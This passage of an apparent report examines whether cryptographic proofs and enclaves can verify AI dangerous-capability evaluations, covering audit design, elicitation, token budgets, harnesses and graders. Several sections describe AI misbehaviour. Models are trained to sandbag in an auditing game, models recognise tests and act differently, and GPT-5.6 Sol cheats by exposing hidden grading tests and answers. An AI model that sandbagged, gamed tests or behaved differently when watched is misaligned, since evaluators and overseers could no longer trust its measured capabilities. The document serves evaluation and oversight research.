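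The trial does show why a high score on written questions isn't enough to establish a danger. A low score isn't enough to rule one out either, if the questions omit the kind of help that matters in practice. A trial comes closer to measuring the danger, but it takes weeks of laboratory work with many people, so a developer can't repeat it for every new version of a model. Developers could reasonably use trials to check which quick tests predict uplift, and then rely on those tests.

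Cryptography is less useful in a trial. The researchers could commit to their plan and to the list that assigns people to groups, so that they couldn't later move a successful participant to the other group. But cryptography can't prove what a person did at a laboratory bench the way it can prove what a model computed, so readers have to trust the people who watched the work and judged the results.

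### A model that passes the audit and fails on fresh data

Even a valid test can give a misleading result if the developer knows the test items before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its secret model meets a standard. Their example is an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims and saves money by denying them. The auditor sends the company a set of cases, the company commits to a model, and the company then proves that the model judges enough of those cases correctly.

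The experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on six public collections of records about subjects such as employment, credit and crime. For each collection, the researchers gave the dishonest company an audit set of 1,000 records, or 500 for the smallest collection, and held back 30% of the data to represent real use. The company could use the audit set when preparing its training data, so its model could pass the audit with a score above 99% and still score below 30% on fresh records.

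No cryptographic step failed. The company committed to one model, ran it on the agreed data and proved the true result. The trick worked even when the company knew only part of the audit set, and common statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data didn't expose it. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Several of the schemes don't specify when the company sees the data, or explicitly allow public data.

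A developer whose model must score below a danger ceiling would want the opposite result, a model that fails the known items but keeps the skill. The experiments didn't test this. They also used classifiers rather than large language models, although preliminary results suggest that variants work on neural networks. Proofs about language models still have the same weakness, because they cover only the items tested.

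The repaired protocol changes the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh set of cases at random and sends it to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the standard on those cases.

Since the company has already fixed its model, it can't fit the model to the cases. Luck and colleagues prove what a pass then means for an accuracy audit. Let $t$ be the highest error rate the auditor wants to permit, $n$ the number of cases and $\delta$ an allowance for chance. The auditor accepts a model with a measured error rate of up to $t+\delta$, and a pass shows that the true error rate is at most $t+2\delta$. The chance that a worse model passes is at most

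$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 0.02, this probability is below one in a thousand. With only 200 cases, the same certainty requires a $\delta$ of about 0.14, so a score of 35% on the invented test would rule out only true success rates above about 49%. An exact calculation would give a somewhat narrower range, but the uncertainty would still be large with so few cases.

The protocol also uses up test items. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on public test data, or if it reuses data that the model's owner has largely learned. A test author who sends the items to the developer therefore needs new ones for the next model. An enclave would reduce this need because the developer never sees the items, so the author can use them again.

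Finding a source for the fresh cases is a harder problem. An auditor can pick at random from the real claims an insurer receives, but nobody has a similar stream of requests from people planning attacks. Experts would have to write a large pool of items, or define a procedure for generating them, and the test would use a random sample. The guarantee would then cover the whole pool, including items the developer has never seen, but not dangers the experts left out.

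### Sharing the work of grading

Larger samples need more grading, which is expensive when experts have to read every reply. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a way for the developer to do most of this work without having to be trusted. In an interactive proof of proximity, a checker with few resources finds out whether a claim is close to the truth by questioning a stronger party it doesn't trust.

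In the simplest version, the developer grades all the replies and sends the auditor the marks, and the auditor regrades a random sample. Suppose the model solved 80 of the 200 items and the developer reports 66. At least 14 marks must then be false, and an auditor who regrades 50 replies has about a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. The fuller protocols in the paper need about the same amount of grading, but the two sides exchange less data.

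The amount of grading depends on the gap, $g$, between the errors the auditor will tolerate and those it must catch. The developer's grading grows in proportion to $1/g^2$ and the auditor's in proportion to $1/g$, so halving the gap quadruples the developer's work but only doubles the auditor's.

How much the auditor saves overall depends on where the items come from. If a public program generates them, a later lottery draw can decide which ones to use, so neither side can steer the choice. The developer grades this set once, and any number of auditors can check the result. For one claim, a gap of 5 percentage points, and a 5% chance of an unlucky draw, the formula for the set's size gives about 11,800 items. If the items must come from real life, the auditor has to collect the full sample itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of questioning the developer can avoid this when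 the rate being measured is not close to 0 or 1.

The method tolerates some honest disagreement between graders. If the developer's graders and the auditor's reach opposite verdicts on 4% of replies, the gap between the score and its ceiling has to be more than 8 points to settle the case. The invented score is 2 points below its ceiling, so the graders would have to disagree on fewer than 1% of replies. Experts judging whether a long answer would really help an attacker will probably disagree more often than that.

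The method also fits secret tests badly because the developer needs to see the items to grade the replies, and a lottery draw from a public generator reveals them to everyone. It assumes that the model stays fixed, which a commitment could guarantee. Couteau and colleagues limit the certificate to one generator, one model and one scoring rule. If the generated items differ from the real situation, the error in the claim can grow by as much as that difference, which the protocol doesn't measure. Someone has to show separately that the generated items resemble those that matter.

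### Opening ten items at random

Cryptography can make it easier for outsiders to inspect a secret test, but experts still have to do the inspecting. The invented test's author could commit to each of the 200 items separately, using a different random number for each, so that it can reveal some without the rest. After the test, a public lottery draw picks 10 items. The author shows these, with their reference answers and random numbers, to experts whom both sides have cleared to see hazardous material, and the experts check them against the published commitments. The author therefore can't choose which items the experts see or swap a bad item for a better one.

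If 60 of the 200 items are faulty, the chance that all 10 opened items are sound is

$$\frac{\binom{140}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}} \approx 0.026$$

The experts would thus encounter at least one faulty item about 97% of the time. The chance is lower when faults are rarer, as the table shows.

| Faulty items among 200 | Chance of meeting at least one when opening 10 | When opening 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (30%, the rate OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro) | 97% | over 99% |
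| 33 (16.5%, about the minimum in SWE-bench Verified) | 84% | over 99% |
| 10 (5%) | 41% | 95% |
| 4 (2%, the margin below the ceiling) | 19% | 69% |

Opening 10 items is therefore a good way to catch a carelessly made test, but it does little to support a result close to the ceiling. Four wrongly rejected answers would be enough to move the invented score from 33% to the ceiling. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those four items, the experts would have to open 105, more than half of the test. Even finding no faults in 10 items is weak evidence of high quality, since that would happen about 5% of the time if a quarter of all items were faulty.

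Each opened item becomes known to more people, and the author may have to retire it from future tests. If the material is hazardous, each additional reader is also a risk. An author could limit both problems by opening items only after the test and showing different items to different experts.

The experts could also open items that the model failed, instead of a random selection from the whole test. OpenAI did this in its first audit, and it is an efficient way to find tests that reject good answers. If all 33 faulty items in the second row of the table were among the model's 134 failures, 10 items drawn from the failures would include at least one faulty item about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a draw from the whole test. But reviewers who look only at failures will miss items that are too easy or that accept wrong answers, and removing only the faulty items they find would raise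 the score. A fair review would draw from both the failed and the passed items and report the results separately.

These probabilities assume that an expert who sees a faulty item recognises it. People had already cleaned SWE-bench Verified once before OpenAI found 82 bad problems in it, and two audits of SWE-Bench Pro found different fault rates. If experts recognise only half of the faulty items they see, the 97% falls to about 80%. Experts may also need to see the model's replies, because an item can look reasonable until it rejects a correct answer.

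An expert can spot a faulty answer key in a single item, but a missing subject is harder to notice from a sample. Ten questions about theory would make an expert suspect that the test neglects practical skills, but an expert shown ten good questions on different subjects could easily miss that the other 190 leave out one of the main routes to harm. The experts would need the full list of subjects and the number of items on each. The author could commit to that list together with the items, and publish it where the subjects aren't sensitive.

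## Whether the model was tested at full strength

If the experts find no faults in the ten items they open and agree that the list of subjects is complete, the 200 items make a good test. But the score of 66 still depends on how the testers prompted the model, which tools they gave it and when they stopped. In the rough calculation with invented figures, the outsider put the chance that the testers had brought out the model's full strength at only 0.6.

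### Proving a capability and proving its absence

Let $c$ stand for the conditions of a test: the prompts, the harness, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the number of tokens the model may use. The score $s$ depends on the weights $W$ and on $c$. A valid proof establishes the score under the one set of conditions that the developer used. The model's best possible score is therefore at least that high:

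$$\max_{c}\, s(W,c) \ge 0.33$$

The words "safe to release" need an inequality in the other direction, where $c$ ranges over all the conditions a user could arrange:

$$\max_{c}\, s(W,c) < 0.35$$

A single run scoring 33% proves that the model's maximum score is at least 33%, but no finite number of runs can prove that the maximum is below 35%, because another prompt or tool might raise the score.

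Proofs are therefore better suited to showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A company that advertises a skilled programming model needs only one good result, and a proof can verify it. Critics of a safety claim also need only one result. If an outsider got the released model to do something the developer had said it couldn't do, they could use South and colleagues' challenge procedure to make the provider prove that the tested weights had produced the reply.

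Luck and colleagues judge a model by a random sample of fresh items, which is a common way to support a general claim. Their auditor draws those items from a known pool, but nobody has a pool of all the methods attackers might try. Attackers also don't choose methods at random, since they keep whatever works best.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that, with current methods, even more thorough testing can't establish the most a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out all its capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which deals with AI for hacking, calls a provider's result a lower bound for the same reason. The result depends on the provider's own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget, and someone with a better harness or more computing power can exceed it.

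Some safety claims can still be well supported despite the asymmetry. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, gives GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says an argument from inability can be strong if the developer shows a large margin of safety, since later improvements in tools and software could make a model more capable. For misuse, evaluators also need to consider only what people can get a model to do. But the invented model is 2 points below its ceiling, so the claim that it is safe depends on how much different conditions could change its score.

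### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 62.7% on it with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, which runs the test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

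| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Standard harness | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Score, Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Cost, Standard harness | $49,791 | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
| Cost, Provider Adapter | $23,457 | $21,298 | $19,285 | $18,817 | $18,147 | $17,332 |

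A proof would certify all twelve scores as correct. ARC Prize publishes both sets because the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's features. A safety claim needs the result from the stronger harness, because an attacker will use whatever works.

Readers easily overlook such conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

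OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference. OpenAI's staff read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and noticed that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped older moves as the history grew. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output tokens to about a sixth. These are OpenAI's own figures, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with them.

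Games of this kind depend heavily on memory, so the harness probably matters more than in a test of 200 separate questions. But a test in which the model must carry out a long attack step by step also depends on memory. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites similar evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests models. METR found that on some agent tasks, changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes in model version.

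### Token budgets in hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the 2024 enclave trial under its former name, has found that token budgets can greatly affect results in tests of a dangerous capability. In a study with the security company Irregular, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a selection of its private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

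AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of The Last Ones, a practice network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have correctly reported that every model failed. AISI also estimated how long a hacking task the newest models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length grew from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, results were still improving at a limit of 100 million tokens.

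To show how this affects safety decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the invented model improved at the same rate, it would need about 30% more tokens to go from 33% to its ceiling.

Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Models may gain little on written biology questions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns, however, that a test's limits on turns or time can cause an apparent plateau.

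Proofs of inference can't yet cover such long runs, which far exceed the limits of FlashProve and Sable. If each of the 2,000 attempts in the invented test used 50 million tokens, proving all 100 billion at FlashProve's speed would take one graphics processor about 29 years, even if the system could handle texts of that length. A developer who insists on a proof may therefore have to run a short test, which tends to give a lower score.

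Safeguards can change a result even more, as they did in SecureBio's DNA-screening task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends that developers publish results both with and without safeguards, and treat even the results without safeguards as lower bounds. Readers can't tell whether a single proved score was measured with safeguards unless the proved statement includes the system prompt, the filters and the model version.

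### Models that hold back

A developer could also train a model to underperform on tests, and a future model might hold back without anyone intending it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators would notice. The researchers, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to hold back on some tests. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five.

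The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of holding back and said it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was holding back. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers, it classified two correctly.

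Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying sandbagging models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance, although the blue team ran out of time on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result only after the game. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a test with a ceiling, because the evaluator needs the restored score and doesn't have to explain the earlier one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training now to remove possible sandbagging. Training on other kinds of task or only on refusals didn't work.

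The evidence is limited because there was only one blue team, both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might resist training more than theirs did. Their set-up is closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to that of a scheming model.

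A commitment fixes a model's weights whether or not the model is sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on tests, and a proof would confirm a sandbagging model's low score. Petrie and colleagues, whose proposed hardware is partly meant for verified evaluations, concede that making tests robust against training a model to sandbag is "a very difficult open problem". They suggest that the hardware could verify that no such training took place, but consider this very hard to do while keeping the training private.

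Retraining also complicates any proof, because the retrained model no longer matches the commitment. The developer would also have to prove that the training was done as claimed, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have done only for far smaller models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can perform well for customers and badly for evaluators only if it can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can do this when asked. Twelve models each read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies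 did better than its predecessors.

These figures measure an ability that a model may not use unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that one common kind of measurement doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the test while taking it. But models sometimes mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of remarking on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested also increased in its o3 model and newer ones during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That training aimed to improve the models' capabilities, so awareness of being tested can grow without anyone teaching it.

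A model may also change its behaviour without mentioning it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by the nonprofit Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the person asking seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

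Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a study in which it had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models with another in which it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Refusals matter in dangerous-capability tests because a refused item counts as a failure. In a third study, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

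None of these findings shows a released model deliberately failing a test for dangerous capabilities. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR there was strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam is more worried and has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that don't believe they are being watched. Encryption doesn't help here, because the model has to read the test items even in a double-blind evaluation.

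### What good elicitation needs

Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of access that help outside evaluators find hidden capabilities. Testing a version of the model without refusal training or filters shows abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The model's written reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, and access to the model's internal activity can expose others. The evaluator also needs to know about the developer's methods, such as which harness it used and whether its internal tests gave conflicting results.

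Testing a model at full strength takes time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OpenAI's Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days but received four, according to NPR, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own harness or repeat runs that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the released version differs from the tested one. A cryptographic commitment to the weights would at least reveal the difference.

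Evaluators must also be free to change their plan when they see something unexpected. OpenAI found the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness by reading attempts and trying other settings. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections that came first. AISI therefore didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, though someone who saw only a score of zero might have.

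### Committing to a minimum effort

An advocate of cryptographic verification could reply that a developer can also commit to a level of effort. Before the hypothetical test, the developer might register a promise to switch off all safeguards, use a specified harness, allow 50 million tokens for each of 10 attempts at every item, and fine-tune the model on one correct answer for each type of task. An enclave could attest that the run met these terms.

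Under such a commitment, the developer couldn't quietly cap the tokens, leave the refusals on or skip the fine-tuning. Critics would know the terms before the result, and could object that 50 million tokens are too few or that the harness is weak. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 2,000 of them would cost about $20,000, which isn't prohibitive.

Someone still has to judge whether the minimum is high enough, and spending is a poor guide. The most expensive run in ARC Prize's results for Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. A rule that required at least $40,000 would have excluded the higher-scoring run. Reasoning effort is also a poor guide, because with the Standard harness Astra did worse at low effort than with none.

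A more promising rule is to keep testing until extra effort stops raising the score. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks with more tokens. The developer could commit to doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than one point. With only 200 items, though, chance would often end the test too soon. If a doubling truly added 5.4 points and the runs were independent, about 18% of comparisons would still show a gain of less than one point. The rule also covers only tokens, and a score that has stopped rising with more tokens might jump again with a better harness or a little fine-tuning.

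The right minimum also depends on who might misuse the model. Fifty million tokens may be far more than an amateur would use and far less than a government would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they show that their elicitation matches what attackers could do. One company received 50% because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without relating them to the effort attackers would make. A cryptographic commitment would have kept the company from changing that list unnoticed, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing account of attackers' effort. The grade also depended on people's judgment of the company's argument.

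Testers can also come to treat a fixed minimum as the whole plan. If they discover a better prompt on the last day, they should use it, so the commitment should allow runs beyond the minimum, which the developer would enter in the register alongside the promised ones.

### Which of these needs an enclave could serve

Enclaves could help with elicitation in a way that proofs can't. Developers restrict access partly because they fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets or even the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy-preserving tools, including enclaves, could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but they expect that these tools will first have to become more efficient and easier to operate.

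| What evaluators need | What an enclave could do | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusals or filters | Run it without letting the evaluator copy it | Show that it has the same skills as the released model |
| Fine-tuning | Train on the evaluator's data while both sides' files stay hidden | Choose the data and the amount of training |
| Access to internal activity | Run approved analysis code and release the findings | Approve the code and interpret the findings |
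| Transcripts | Send them to the evaluator alone | Agree to release them, read them and keep them secure |
| Freedom to change the plan | Accept new prompts for a harness both sides have approved | Review any new code |
| Time and contact with the developer's staff | Nothing | Grant both |

Fine-tuning is probably the most valuable of these, given how well it worked in the auditing game. The evaluator could send one correct answer into the enclave, then train and test the model there, and the attestation could show that the retrained model came from the committed weights. But for a leading model, this would require the clusters of enclaves that Trask and colleagues name as their next step. Enclaves that release only a total score would help least, since nobody could see why the model failed.

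Evaluators learn things from the developer's staff that an enclave cannot provide. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an evaluator with a million documents and nobody to ask gets as little done as one with no documents.

The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, and evaluators can use that knowledge while hiding the test items from the developer. OpenAI designed the features behind the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize used them in its own test. But a developer that wants a low score has no reason to offer its best harness. As with hidden code, the parties could require the test to use the same harness as the developer's commercial product. This would rule out a deliberately weak set-up, but evaluators would still need to try their own harnesses,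 because attackers can build better ones than the product uses.

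## Whether the published conclusion follows from the score

Even if the 200 items are sound and the testers got the model's best performance, the developer still has to get from 66 correct answers to "safe to release". In the rough calculation with invented figures, the outsider gave this step a 0.8 chance of being right. Besides comparing 33% with 35%, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer and how much uncertainty to allow for.

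### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that SecureBio also tested. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve to the success rates, which fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, but it may need only minutes for them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long a model can keep running.

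GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. The model once hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests for grading its work, and another time it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

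| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate depend on how well the evaluators detect it, and treats a model that took a shortcut as one that couldn't have done the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it avoided, and puts the estimate far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. The harness prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats, so a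 differently worded test could have produced three different figures.

A proof could certify each of the three results (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours). The evaluator would commit to the transcripts and to a label marking each attempt as honest or cheating, then prove that the stated formula produces the result from them. The proof would not check the labels, although each one is a judgement about what the task allowed.

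The best treatment depends on the question. An attempt that skipped the engineering is weak evidence of whether the model could do weeks of engineering unaided. But for someone who worries about models breaking out of their test environments, the exploit is itself a dangerous skill. News readers had little help choosing between treatments. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the 11.3 hours with the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which is about equal, and Claude Mythos, which is ahead, and translates 270 hours into nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

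METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three figures. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review was about confidentiality and changed no conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

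In an earlier case, the conclusion depended more on the measurement. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. But METR also relied on there being no worrying changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

Evaluators can also draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Someone might take the cheating as a sign that GPT-5.6 Sol is dangerous. METR found it somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour and would probably notice worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That argument is reasonable, but it means that the rate of cheating alone can't show whether a model is dangerous.

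### A jury of AI models

The AILuminate benchmark supplied AVERI's prompts in the Gemini pilot. According to Ghosh and colleagues, several language models each classify a written reply as breaking or following the benchmark's rules, and a formula combines the results. To train some of these models, two contractors had three people label each reply in a sample, and the majority decided. People also check a small share of the combined results. MLCommons keeps the choice of models and the formula secret, because a developer who had them could filter its chatbot's replies through the same system and earn a perfect score.

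A zero-knowledge proof could show that this jury had marked a set of replies without revealing how the jury works. Readers would then know that the jury had called a reply harmless, but not whether the jury was right.

That difference is large in practice, since Ghosh and colleagues consider the jury's mistakes the greatest source of error they have observed. They designed the jury to let few harmful replies through, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. The resulting uncertainty about a chatbot can span several grades.

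The grades are also relative. MLCommons divides a chatbot's percentage of rule-breaking replies by that of a reference system, based on the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", a ratio from 1.5 to 3 earns "Fair", and anything higher earns "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues argue that the jury's bias largely cancels out because it affects the reference too, but this is true only if the jury errs about equally often on both systems. Suppose it flags 30 of 1,000 replies from a chatbot and 25 of 1,000 from the reference, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and a grade of "Good". If 2 of the chatbot's flags and 10 of the reference's are mistakes, the correct ratio is 28 to 15, or about 1.9, and the grade should be "Fair", but a cryptographic proof of the "Good" would still be valid.

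Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade to help people without technical knowledge answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system. But the public results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power". A good result means that the testers found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. The page also warns of "considerable variance" between test results and actual behaviour, because the prompts are a selection from endless possibilities and automatic grading of subjective criteria is noisy. But a person who sees only the grade "Very Good" is likely to take it as a yes.

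Experts can't prove that a grader judges well, but they can regrade a sample of its verdicts and estimate how often it is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and $b$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the measured score is $s$, the corrected score is

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the hypothetical score of 33% corrects to 35.2%, just above the ceiling. The correction is only as accurate as the experts' verdicts.

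The choice of grader is a judgement too. On ExploitGym, a test that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, a judge decides whether a successful attack used the intended flaw. Anthropic (2026) reports that it used Claude Mythos 5.1 as the judge when testing that same model. A model may well overlook its own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public grader for a related test could not identify accurately enough which flaw an attack had used, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check.

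Recent corrections to system cards suggest which mistakes a proof would catch. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a grading change that the published runs hadn't used. A proof tied to the grading program would have revealed the mismatch. The same update changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section, and no proof about a computation would detect a wrong word in a summary. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench because it had configured the test wrongly. A proof would have certified the misconfigured run, though a reader who examined the committed settings might have noticed the error.

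### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

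Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of these flaws from training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra also did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

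The Critical threshold, however, requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened systems, or to carry out new kinds of complete attack given only a high-level goal. No score corresponds to "many", so someone at OpenAI had to decide that a browser, an operating system and the benchmarks were enough. The verdict meant delays and extra work for OpenAI, so outsiders have little reason to suspect it of exaggerating. They have more reason to examine its judgement that the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model anyway.

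Astra's biology results depended on a scoring choice much like METR's. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80% based on experts' answers. Astra got 38 right, or 63%. OpenAI also counts questions that Astra refused or only partly answered because of its safety training as successes, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out in its own tests of Astra. Doing the same on OpenAI's test would give about 86%, if the 16 questions that raised the score were the only refusals. OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three, and its earlier system cards used it too. With this method, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

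OpenAI introduced three tests for the Critical level in biology and retired two older ones in the same document that reported Astra's results. It set the new thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. In one of the new tests, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three tests in the new set, so OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical. OpenAI says it was working on replacement tests before it began testing Astra. A cryptographic commitment to the threshold, published before that testing began, would let an outsider check that OpenAI set the threshold before it knew Astra's score.

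### Anthropic's decisions about Opus 5.5

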